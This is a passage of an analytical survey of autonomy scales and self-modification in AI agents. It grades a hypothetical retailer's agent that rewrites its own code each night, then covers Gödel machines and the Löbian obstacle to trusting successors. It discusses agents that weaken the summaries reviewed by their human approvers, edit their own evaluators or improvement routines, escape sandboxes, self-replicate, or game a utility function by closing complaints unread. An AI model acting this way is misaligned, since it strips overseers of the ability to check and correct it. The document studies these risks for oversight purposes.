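But an agent can write code without modifying itself, and modify itself without writing code. An agent that writes a ten-line script to add up a spreadsheet, runs it and deletes it has reached the top level without changing itself, while one that rewrites only its own prompts every night may never reach that level. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the spreadsheet agent if it ran its script within set limits. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which under the scale's wording would rule out many ordinary coding agents. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which can be true only under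 a narrower definition.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy because the risks to people grow as people give up control. They examine fourteen values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. On security, they argue that developers at the lower four levels control which code an agent can access and can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code could create breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, also grow with autonomy, but they find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They reason from possible harms and don't measure how often these occur. A blanket ban would also cover the agent in a closed environment that Feng and colleagues consider potentially justifiable. The security argument still applies to the retailer, since every tool its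 agent builds at night is new code.

*Introduction to Agents*, a Google white paper (Blount, Gulli and colleagues, 2025), presents self-modification as progress. It classifies agents to help product leaders decide what kind to build. Level 0 is a language model on its own. A Level 1 agent uses tools, a Level 2 agent plans tasks with several parts, and Level 3 is a team of agents. Level 4, the "Self-Evolving System", can identify an ability it lacks and "dynamically create new tools or even new agents" to supply it. In the paper's example, a project-manager agent preparing to launch headphones finds that it can't follow what people say about them on social media. It calls a tool for creating agents, and the system builds a new agent for the job, tests it and adds it to the team. The description of Level 4 doesn't mention anyone approving the addition. It covers additions to a system, but not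 changes to the model's weights or the existing control code.

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) sets a similar milestone for its highest level, "Ultimate AGI", at which a system given a goal, even a vague one, can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". People still supply the goal, whereas the ISO definition requires a system that can change its goal or domain.

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, gives self-modification the same high rank but draws the opposite conclusion. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation, and offers his six levels as a draft for discussion. At Level 1, a person approves every action before the agent takes it. At Level 2, a person approves a whole plan, and at Level 3, the agent acts alone within set boundaries, such as a spending limit. At Level 4, people mainly watch for anomalies. Level 5 includes "the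 ability to set goals and potentially modify its own behavior", with only strategic oversight from people. Reavis writes that the controls needed to operate safely at Level 5 "don't exist yet", and he advises companies to treat it as a research question.

### From "open" to "autopoietic"

Gipiškis and colleagues created a level for self-modification by extending an older scale. The original is the second half of Simmler and Frischknecht's taxonomy, which measures "technical autonomy", or how much freedom a machine has in carrying out its tasks. A system's level depends on four yes-or-no questions:

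- Can an observer trace how the system gets from input to output?
- Does the same input always lead to the same output?
- Can the system learn from experience?
- Can it expand its original input, for example by cooperating with other systems or gathering data flexibly?

The first of the five levels is a fully traceable system, such as a simple calculator. Each later level changes one answer. The fifth is an "open" system, which learns and can draw on data that nobody specified in advance.

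Gipiškis and colleagues add a sixth level for "autopoietic" systems, a term from biology for things that produce and maintain themselves. An autopoietic AI system modifies its own components and structure or can replicate without human help, so a program that copies itself unchanged could qualify. They say in a note that they split the original scale's "openness" category into cooperation and self-modification. But openness in the original scale concerns where a system gets its data and which other systems it works with, not changes to its own parts, so self-modification is a new criterion. The closest match in the original scale is the question about learning, which doesn't distinguish an agent that stores a note from one that rewrites its control code.

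*Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) also moves the top of this scale towards self-modification, describing the fifth level as "open and co-evolving systems" that may revise their goals or parameters over time. The original taxonomy does not include revising goals. Simmler and Frischknecht expected people to extend it as technology advanced, so neither addition is improper, but a reader who knows only the later versions would misunderstand what the original measures.

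The extended scale also appears to contain a mistake. Simmler and Frischknecht describe levels 2 to 5 as non-transparent. Gipiškis and colleagues describe level 2 as non-transparent and levels 3 to 6 as transparent, meaning that a supervisor can observe how the system determines its outputs. They give no reason for the change, and it conflicts with their claim that each level has all the risks of the levels below it and some new ones. A transparent system at level 6 would not have the risks that come from opacity at level 2. The change also conflicts with Simmler and Frischknecht's reasoning that once a system can learn, the route from input to output may change, and people can no longer fully trace it.

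Read literally, the sixth level would exclude nearly every system in this field. Nobody can fully observe how a large language model turns its input into output, so an agent built on one would not count as autopoietic however much it rewrote itself. The wording could affect technical standards, because Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their paper to supply text for them.

Even with that corrected, the scale has gaps. Five yes-or-no properties allow 32 combinations, and the six levels cover only six. For example, a system that modifies itself but doesn't cooperate with other systems doesn't fit any level.

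Gipiškis and colleagues advise companies not to build autonomous systems from general-purpose models unless they can verify that adequate supervision is in place. They also want model developers to discourage or even forbid customers from building highly autonomous systems. The risks they associate with autopoietic systems are escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and self-replication.

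### The scales compared

The ISO entry is a definition, included because it sets a threshold for autonomy.

| Scale | What it measures | Top level | Does self-modification appear? | Oversight prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Division of work between person and computer | Computer acts with the person out of the loop | No | Each level sets the person's part |
| SAE J3016 | Division of driving between driver and vehicle | Level 5: vehicle drives under all conditions | No | Driver engaged or ready to take over up to Level 3 |
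| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The AI's role in working with people | AI as an agent: fully autonomous | No | Careful choice of how people and AI interact |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Work done without the principal | A.5: all tasks without oversight or control | Only on the separate scale for goals | Possibly continuous monitoring and override at A.4; avoid A.5 unless contained, limited and aligned |
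| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 5: user as observer | No, but changes require a new certificate | Logs and an emergency off-switch at Level 5 |
| Simmler and Frischknecht, technical autonomy | Traceability, learning and openness | Level 5: open system | Learning appears; changes to the system's own parts do not | More monitoring and explanation as autonomy rises |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | The same, plus self-modification or replication | Level 6: autopoietic system | Yes | Do not build without verified supervision |
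| ISO/IEC 22989 definition | Ability to change goal or domain of use | No levels of autonomy in the definition | Only as a change of goal or domain | None in the definition |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Model creates and executes new code | Partly: new code need not change the agent | Do not develop |
| Blount and colleagues | What an agent system can do | Level 4: self-evolving system | Yes, as new tools and agents | None in the level's description |
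| *How Far Are We From AGI* | Progress towards general AI | Level 3: fully self-evolves towards a given goal | Yes | None in the level's description |
| Reavis | How far people approve and supervise actions | Level 5: sets goals, may modify its own behaviour | Yes | Do not deploy in companies; adequate controls do not exist |

### Placing the customer-service agent

Most of these scales give the retailer's agent one level for its supervised work by day and another for its unsupervised rewriting at night.

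| Scale | Handling complaints by day | Rewriting itself at night |
|---|---|---|
| Simmler and Frischknecht, automation | Level 2 of 5 for account actions | Level 4 or 5, depending on whether it reports the change |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Level 4 of 5 | Level 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.3, on a scale from A.0 to A.5 | A.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | Level 5 |
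| Reavis | Level 1, on a scale from 0 to 5 | Level 5, in part |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Second-highest of five | Highest |
| Blount and colleagues | Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Level 4 |

The scales assign different levels even to the agent's daytime work. Reavis puts approval of each action at Level 1, because the person remains the decision-maker. Feng and colleagues put the approver at Level 4, because the agent plans and does the work and turns to its user only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. Level 4 fits the retailer's agent, which looks up orders and answers customers without asking anyone. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, who approves nothing, while the approver works for the retailer. Their five roles don't include a third person who supervises the agent on someone else's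 behalf.

The first four scales don't mention rewriting, so their night-time levels need some interpretation. These scales grade people's part in a task, and if the nightly rewrite counts as a task, people have no part in it. The scales can therefore give the agent a high grade, but only if somebody asks about the rewrite, and a vendor would presumably prefer to report the daytime level.

Reavis recommends different oversight for each level, so it matters whether the retailer classifies the agent by what it does during the day or at night. He suggests that a Level 1 system might need only the business owner's approval and an annual review, but an agent that installs a new version every night could change 365 times between reviews. He would not have a company deploy a Level 5 system at all. The agent doesn't fully match Level 5 either, since it modifies its own behaviour but doesn't choose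 its own goals. Reavis leaves open whether one system can have different levels for different actions. If it can't, the retailer would have to pick a single level, which would leave out either the rewriting or the approvals.

The remaining scales and definitions grade the system as a whole:

- On Simmler and Frischknecht's scale of technical autonomy, the agent is hard to trace, gives varying outputs and learns, so it is at least at Level 4. It reaches Level 5 if it can connect itself to new sources of data. An agent with fixed code, a memory and unrestricted web search would also reach Level 5, so the rewriting makes no difference.
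- For Gipiškis and colleagues, the agent is autopoietic if it also cooperates with other systems and the reader ignores the requirement of transparency.
- Under the ISO definition, the agent isn't autonomous if the retailer keeps its goal and domain out of its reach. If the nightly job can edit a prompt that states the goal, the answer is less clear.
- The agent evolves without human intervention, as Level 3 of *How Far Are We From AGI* requires. But that level also demands abilities far beyond any human's, which a complaint handler doesn't need.

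J3016 covers only vehicles, so the agent has no place on it.

### Whether a scale needs to cover self-modification

A scale that leaves out self-modification may still serve its purpose. Simmler and Frischknecht write that what a taxonomy captures is a choice, and that the right dimensions and number of levels depend on its aims. By that standard, J3016 can reasonably leave it out. A person in the driver's seat needs to know whether to watch the road, and the level provides that information. If the car rewrote its software every night, someone would have to check each morning that it still qualified for its level, but the level would still describe the driver's duties.

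This defence is weaker for interface design, which is part of the purpose of Feng and colleagues' scale. The scale helps a developer decide when an agent should stop and ask its user, and that decision is useful only while it stays in force. In the retailer's agent, the rules for when to ask may be in control code that the nightly job can edit. One rewrite could then move the agent from Level 4 to Level 5 without any developer deciding that it should. A scale meant for such agents should at least record whether the agent can change its own level.

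Feng and colleagues' certificates would catch the change, but they would require repeated testing. To find an agent's level, they suggest running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a target score. They acknowledge that this could be costly, since placing an agent at Level 1 takes five rounds. A tester could save effort by starting near the expected level, but the retailer would still need new results after every rewrite.

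Liability is a harder test, because Simmler and Frischknecht want their taxonomy to help people attribute responsibility. Under the automation list, a person who approves every refund is an obvious candidate for blame. That remains so even if they approved a bad refund because a nightly rewrite had cut the customer's earlier claims from the summary.

Simmler and Frischknecht anticipate part of this problem, which is one reason they have a second scale, for technical autonomy. They argue that greater technical autonomy makes a machine's actions harder to trace, so people need to monitor it more. However, an agent with fixed code and web search can reach the same top level on that scale as one that rewrites its own summaries. A court would probably want to distinguish them, because an engineer wrote the routine that left out the claims only in the agent with fixed code. For the self-evolving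 agent, the court would have to ask who allowed it to change the routine.

Reavis can't use the same defence, because his scale is meant to match controls to systems. He places self-modification at the end of a sequence in which systems need less and less human approval, but self-modification and reduced approval can occur separately. EURISKO rewrote its own heuristics around 1980 while Lenat reviewed the results every morning. A driverless taxi can carry passengers all day with software that only engineers change. A single scale has to rank one of these systems above the other, and either order will be wrong for some purposes.

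Separate ratings avoid that problem, but they don't give a simple answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine their four ratings into a profile, and they note that changes to an agent's architecture or tools can alter its profile significantly. But none of the four ratings covers what an agent may change about itself, which Tan calls its "revision authority". The retailer could draw up an accurate profile one evening and be unable to tell from it whether it would still be accurate the next morning.

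## Grading a system by what it is allowed to change

Tan has also built a scale that grades a system by its revision authority, meaning the highest kind of decision that an AI may revise on its own, regardless of how capable the AI is. Tan wrote the scale for computer systems such as databases and schedulers, but most of it also applies to agents.

### Five levels of decision

Tan sorts decisions into levels by how early in a system's life they become fixed. Each decision determines which options exist at the level below. One example is a cache, a small, fast store that must discard old entries to make room for new ones. The cache's purpose is at the top, such as answering nearly every request within two milliseconds. The design determines whether the cache has a step for discarding entries and what information that step can use. The implementation is the code for that step. The policy is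 one of the settings the code offers, such as discarding whichever entry has gone unused longest. A runtime choice is to discard one particular entry now.

The same levels fit the retailer's customer-service agent:

| Level | What it settles | Example in the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| L0, purpose | What the system is for and what counts as correct | Resolve complaints fairly and within the law |
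| L1, design | Components, interfaces, objective and rules that the system may never break | A person approves every refund |
| L2, implementation | The code behind a fixed interface | The routine that calculates a refund |
| L3, policy | The settings that the code offers | How many days late a parcel must be to count as lost |
| L4, runtime | A single choice | Propose this refund to this customer |

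Runtime choices are frequent and matter little one by one, while design decisions are rare and affect everything below them.

Tan acknowledges that the line between policy and implementation depends on how engineers wrote the system. Changing the number of days is a policy decision if the number is in a settings file but an implementation decision if it is in the program's code, although customers would notice no difference.

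Tan puts two kinds of decision outside these levels. The first is who or what makes the final decision, which for a refund could be a person, a fixed rule or a model. The second is whether to accept a proposed revision.

### A driverless car that revises nothing

A driverless taxi decides when to brake and change lanes, but it has no revision authority over those decisions. Its driving policy is frozen, so it will handle the same junction by the same rules until someone installs new software. Tan gives such a car no grade, even though it ranks near the top of the SAE levels. By contrast, an AI that rewrites a database's code may have wide revision authority but play no part in answering queries.

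Tan then considers the whole fleet. The operator collects records of the cars' failures, uses them to derive a new driving policy, tests it in simulation and sends it to the cars. Tan argues that a grade applies to a system together with this maintenance loop, and that it makes no sense to grade a single parked car.

That seems right, but Tan also grades the fleet loop as self-rewriting, which is doubtful. Under Tan's own levels, a trained model's weights are policy, so retraining them counts only as self-tuning. And if engineers write the new software and decide when to release it, an AI isn't doing the revising.

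### Self-tuning, self-rewriting and self-architecting

The grades take their numbers from the levels, so a lower number means more authority.

- **S3, self-tuning.** An AI changes settings within the range that the code offers. For example, a program might forecast demand and adjust how many servers a website uses.
- **S2, self-rewriting.** An AI writes new code behind the same interfaces.
- **S1, self-architecting.** An AI changes the design itself, while people keep control of the purpose.

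Each grade includes the powers of the grades below it, because anyone who writes new code also has to choose its first settings. There is no S4 because a runtime choice is over as soon as the system makes it, so only the rules behind it can change.

Tan calls the characteristic failure of a self-tuning system "saturation". Suppose the retailer's agent could adjust only the number of days before a parcel counts as lost, and a courier began marking parcels as delivered when they reached a local depot. No number of days would fix that, so the agent would keep trying numbers while its results got worse. It could not conclude that it needed a different rule, because rules are one level above what it is allowed to change.

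A self-rewriting system could write the new rule. Tan says coding agents have only recently made this grade possible, and calls self-architecting "aspirational". Self-architecting is difficult because engineers write a system's tests to fit its design. If an AI redesigns the system, the tests have to change too, and someone must check the new tests. Tan concludes that such a system could change its design only as far as people could still follow and audit the result.

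Each grade has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the system can make the revision, but a person or a schedule starts it. In the strong form, the system detects that a revision is needed and starts it. For self-rewriting, the strong form requires a way to detect when tuning has stopped working. Tan thinks most of the practical value is in this detection, since otherwise people have to notice that conditions have changed. It may also be harder than writing the code.

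### The grade of the customer-service agent

The retailer's agent rewrites its code every night on a schedule, so it is weakly self-rewriting, or weak S2. It would be strong S2 if it monitored its own results and started a rewrite at noon because parcel lookups had begun to fail, and if it also met Tan's requirements for verification and a fallback.

Tan sees moving to the strong form as progress, but the people overseeing the agent lose the single daily version that someone could test. An agent that chose when to change might do so twice in an afternoon and then not at all for a month.

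The weak form also covers two quite different arrangements, because Tan counts both an employee and a schedule as external triggers. If an employee has to start each rewrite, the system doesn't change while that employee is away or has doubts. A schedule keeps starting rewrites even if nobody has looked at the results for weeks.

Some of the agent's edits may not belong at S2. Under Tan's classification, giving new information to the step that discards items from a cache is a design decision. By that standard, a new tool that shows the agent where a parcel is would change the design and make the agent partly self-architecting. Prompt edits are harder to classify. Tan treats a table of rules as policy if a program interprets it while running, and a prompt works in much the same way, so an agent that rewrote only its prompts might be merely self-tuning. But a prompt edit could weaken the approver's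 summaries, so a low grade doesn't mean the changes are harmless.

The paper's main purpose is to define the marketing term "AI-native". To qualify, a system needs strong S2, and an AI must also control who or what makes each decision below the design level. People keep control of the purpose, the objective and the rules the system may never break. An AI-native version of the retailer's agent could therefore move refund approval from a person to a program, unless the retailer had made human approval an unbreakable rule.

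### A five-level standard for self-improvement

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey, grades agents on different criteria. It considers who proposes changes, who applies them and who validates them. It then considers whether the system can edit its own improvement mechanism, the procedure that turns feedback into changes, and whether its gains carry over to other kinds of task. This gives five levels:

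1. **Manual improvement.** People make every change.
2. **Assisted improvement.** The system suggests changes or diagnoses faults, but people validate and apply anything substantial.
3. **Programmatic self-improvement.** The system proposes, applies and validates changes to itself, using an improvement mechanism that it can't edit.
4. **Bounded recursive self-improvement.** The system can also rewrite that mechanism, and it keeps improving over the long term within a limited domain.
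5. **General recursive self-improvement.** Its ability to improve carries over to a broad and changing range of tasks.

The survey classifies level 2 as a precursor to self-improvement, so a vendor whose agent only drafts changes for engineers to check would not qualify as selling a self-improving system.

This standard and Tan's grades separate different versions of the retailer's agent:

| Version of the agent | Tan's grade | Five-level standard |
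|---|---|---|
| Engineers make every change | None | Level 1 |
| The agent drafts new code; a person tests and installs it | Weak S2 at most | Level 2 |
| A nightly job adjusts settings | Weak S3 | Level 3 |
| A nightly job rewrites code | Weak S2 | Level 3 |
| The agent rewrites code when it detects a need | S2, with verification and a fallback | Level 3 |
| A nightly job rewrites code, including its own improvement routine | Weak S2, if the design stays fixed | Level 4, if the gains continue |

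Level 3 covers three versions that Tan would grade differently, because the survey's standard doesn't depend on what starts a change or whether it alters a setting or code. Tan's grades don't distinguish an agent that can edit its improvement routine from one that can't.

Levels 4 and 5 depend on an agent's results as well as on what it is allowed to change. An agent with permission to rewrite its improvement routine might never get better at improving. The hyperagents paper, for example, does not claim self-accelerating improvement. For someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent, that permission matters as soon as the agent has it, even if no improvement has followed.

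### Questions for an assessor

There is no official threshold to apply instead. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has an $875,000 grant to work on the problem, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. An assessor will learn more from a few direct questions than from a single grade:

- What can the system change?
- What triggers a change?
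- Who admits it?
- Does it last?
- Can the system edit its evaluator or its improvement procedure?

The best evidence of what a system can change is a list of everything it has permission to write to, install or create. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) mentions plugins, connections to new tool servers, system prompts, additional agents and newly fine-tuned models. After any of these changes, the running agent may no longer match the description somebody approved. A list of files alone isn't enough, because a coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do.

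General labels for the parts of a system that change are less reliable. Gao and colleagues record which parts of each system evolve. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they mark prompts and single-agent architecture but not tools. Yet the system's best-known improvements included better ways to view and edit files, which most engineers would call changes to its tools.

**What triggers it.** An assessor should ask separately what starts the process and where its material comes from. Gao and colleagues define self-evolution by who or what controls the updating. They call learning "passive" if only outside data or schedules trigger it, and "active" if the agent begins its own exploration, reflection or restructuring. The retailer's agent mixes the two. A schedule starts its nightly job, but the agent then studies its own conversations and decides what to change, so calling it passive would understate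 how much it controls.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes three arrangements for approving changes. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal selects changes while people audit the results and control release. In the third, the system validates and applies changes with no human review, as the retailer's nightly job does.

An assessor should also ask who may approve a change that weakens later control. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives the example of an update that lets delivery dispatchers delegate their authority. Deliveries speed up, but a delegate can now bypass a safety check. The paper argues that permission to make deliveries faster should not include permission to give up that check, partly because the people who gain from the speed may not bear the risk. The shortened summaries that speed up refund approvals pose the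 same problem, and someone should be explicitly responsible for accepting or refusing that trade-off.

**Whether it lasts.** A change can outlive the edit that caused it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with an agent whose standing description told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced the description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style:

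| Condition | Score for decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The share of the shift that survived was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

So about two-thirds of the shift remained after the original description was restored to the prompt. The test covered only five tasks and one family of models. It also had no control agent that kept its original description throughout but met the same impatient users, so it is unclear how much of the lasting shift came from the edited description and how much from the users.

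Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the part changes, $c$ how strongly it affects later behaviour, $r$ how reversible it is and $o$ how easily people can observe it. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when $o$ is near zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, the agent's description of itself scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and self-modified weights 0.90. The ranking is an assumption because Tallam chose the input values rather than measuring them. But the formula shows why the part that changes most often may not need the most attention. A prompt that changes every night is still easy to read and restore, but a memory store that changes less often may not be.

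**Whether the evaluator or improvement procedure is editable.** Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes the rules a system works by, the mechanism that changes those rules, and the criterion for judging the changes. For the retailer's agent, these might be the refund routine, the nightly job, and the test of how quickly complaints close. Editing the nightly job can affect every later edit, while editing the test can change what counts as an improvement.

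You can't tell from performance alone which of these has changed. Koch suggests trying the system on new tasks. If only a working rule has changed, the system should perform differently but learn in much the same way as before, whereas a change to the mechanism should alter how it learns across several tasks. Researchers ran this kind of experiment when they moved evolved hyperagents to a new kind of task. For an ordinary product, checking write permissions takes less work and should come first.

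Koch finds no uncontroversial current example of an AI system that revises its own criterion. It would also be hard to tell whether such a revision was an improvement. Suppose the agent replaced speed of closing complaints with the share of complaints that customers don't reopen. If it adopted the new test because it led to faster closing, it was still applying the old criterion. If it adopted the test for some other reason, the retailer would need to know what that reason was and who chose it.

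### What the "self" is

All these questions assume that people agree on what the system is. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (November 2026) asks what the "self" refers to. An improvement loop needs a source for its signal of what is better, and whether that source is inside the system depends on where someone draws the boundary. Salvaggio compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model working on tasks that a program can grade may converge on the same ideas instead of finding new ones.

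Salvaggio supports this with an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the experimental set-up, but they responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. This is evidence about choosing a direction for open-ended research, so it has less bearing on narrower loops such as AIDE², which improved an agent against a standard that people had fixed. The retailer's loop isn't enclosed either, since customers bring new complaints every day and staff set the tests.

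Koch always defines self-modification relative to a stated boundary. A model that an outside program trains does not modify itself, but the model and the training program together may. Widening the boundary to include the program changes which system is under discussion without giving the model any new power over itself. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. That doesn't make Claude a system that rewrites itself, because the code has to pass through a company with its own staff, computers and training runs.

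Some writers use a stricter idea of the self. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* uses the term "hard" recursive self-improvement for an AI that redesigns itself and keeps the same memories and goals, so a self must survive the change. An assessor can usually leave open whether one does. *recursive self improvement is three different things* describes better scaffolding around an unchanged model as improvement "of systems, not of minds", but warns that it could still cause massive harm.

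If a vendor says that an agent improves "without external reprogramming", this can mean that programs, not people, write and install the changes within a stated boundary and over a stated period. The agent is still subject to outside influence. The retailer's agent, for example, depends on a developer's model, customers' messages, and a schedule and tests that staff chose. The boundary should include every program that can alter the running agent, such as Tan's maintenance loop, but exclude people. If it included the engineers, their reprogramming would count as internal, and any company that updated its own software would qualify.

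The boundary also has to stay the same from one claim to the next. A vendor could truthfully tell a safety assessor that the model never changes and tell customers that the agent improves every night.

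## Predicting how a system will behave after it changes itself

An assessor who knows what an agent can change about itself still has to predict how it will behave afterwards. Current self-evolving systems rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone included. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including versions of the agent that don't exist yet. Researchers know a good deal about what such proofs can establish, but mostly for idealised agents that are far more logical than the retailer's agent.

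### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It runs an ordinary problem solver, which may start out mediocre, alongside a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a utility function $u$. This function is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it has proved that, at some time $t$,

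$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at } t) > u(\text{keep the present program at } t)$$

The rewrite then runs, and it may replace everything, including the searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, because a machine that keeps its present program might find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for another one. The proof also accounts for later rewrites, since they affect expected reward.

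"Optimal" here means optimal according to the given utility function and axioms, and people could get either wrong. If the retailer's utility function counted only closed complaints, a Gödel machine might prove that it should close them unread. Axioms can also omit relevant facts about the physical world. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to make an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody could have predicted this from a proof about the intended circuit alone.

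Useful proofs are also scarce. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine may have to pass up some real improvements because it cannot prove they would help, and a machine with limited time will miss more. Some improvements are easy to prove, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes negligible time to install.

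For an agent like the retailer's, writing the axioms may be harder than finding the proofs. To prove that a new prompt raises expected utility, the searcher would need a formal description of how customers react, and theorems about how the model's weights turn that prompt into replies. Schmidhuber points out that axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty is no obstacle in principle, but somebody still has to supply those probabilities.

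Engineers often adopt changes that they can't prove useful, because the changes do well in tests. So Schmidhuber seems wrong to play down the missing proofs by saying that, if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". The Darwin Gödel Machine also adopts changes that do well in tests, so it can accept improvements that a true Gödel machine would have to ignore.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

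A different problem arises when an agent has to vouch for its successor's reasoning as well as its code. Suppose a parent agent considers building a successor that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Both agents reason in the same formal system $T$, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The parent tries to argue as follows:

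1. The successor's code lets it take an action $b$ only if it has a proof in $T$ that $b$ is safe. So if it takes $b$, then $\Box\,\text{safe}(b)$.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true, so $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b)$.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the code. Step 2 looks harmless, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks it:

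$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

In other words, $T$ can prove "if I can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The parent can therefore complete step 2 only for actions that its own system already proves safe. The parent would have to examine the successor's possible actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to do that work.

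The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods guarantee that, for any $\varphi$, there is a sentence $L$ equivalent to $\Box L \to \varphi$. Then:

1. $T$ proves $L \to (\Box L \to \varphi)$, by the definition of $L$.
2. $T$ can also reason about its own proofs, so it proves $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$.
3. If $T$ proves something, it can prove that it has done so: $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$.
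4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
5. Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Together with step 4, this gives $\Box L \to \varphi$.
6. But $\Box L \to \varphi$ is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ has proved $L$, and can therefore prove $\Box L$.
7. Steps 5 and 6 give $\varphi$.

Adding step 2 of the parent's argument as an axiom for all statements would make the system inconsistent. The axiom would also cover false statements such as $0 = 1$, and by Löb's theorem the system could then prove them.

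Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors like itself, generation after generation. The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent in the same way once they allow self-referring sentences.

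The obstacle affects an agent that certifies its own successors, but not a person outside the system who already accepts the axioms of $T$. That person can accept a proof in $T$ without also needing a proof in $T$ that $T$ is sound. A retailer could do this by using a separate, fixed program to check proofs about each night's rewrite. It would face the obstacle only if it let the agent take over the checking and approve changes to the checker.

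### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is for each successor to reason in a weaker formal system than its parent. The parent can then approve the successor, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation can prove less mathematics than the one before, and a chain that starts five levels up ends after five generations. Starting at an infinite level doesn't prevent the chain from ending, because any strictly descending sequence of these levels is finite.

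Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the decline in deductive power. According to Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), both produce an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Both constructions also have odd side effects.

In one construction, each system accepts the next one's proofs on a condition that it can check for any particular number but can't prove for all numbers. The condition might be that the number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The system then proves that some number does encode one, so the agent believes that set theory is inconsistent. The other construction adds an unknown number $k$. As long as $k$ is above zero, the parent may accept for $k-1$ what its successor proves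 for $k$. People outside the system can choose $k$ as large as they like, but it is unclear what $k$ would mean as part of a real agent's beliefs.

Weaver's solution replaces truth with a notion of "assertibility". He notes that the problem becomes much harder if the second agent may act for itself rather than only advise. For a self-modifying machine, the easier version could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The retailer could do this with a familiar arrangement in which the nightly job drafts changes but has no access to the code that installs them.

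Another approach is to consider agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, though he didn't show that they tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

But trusting a successor can also cause failures. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually and doesn't care when. Each day it trusts its successor to press the button, so it leaves the job until tomorrow. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that a sequence of agents reasoning this way may never press it. One suggested fix is to make very late actions count for less, but this would exclude goals that are indifferent to time.

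*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It concludes that the formal limits constrain recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out.

### Reasoning about a smarter successor

A system that could predict every move of its successor would already be as capable as the successor. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A system that improves itself therefore has to reason about its successors abstractly.

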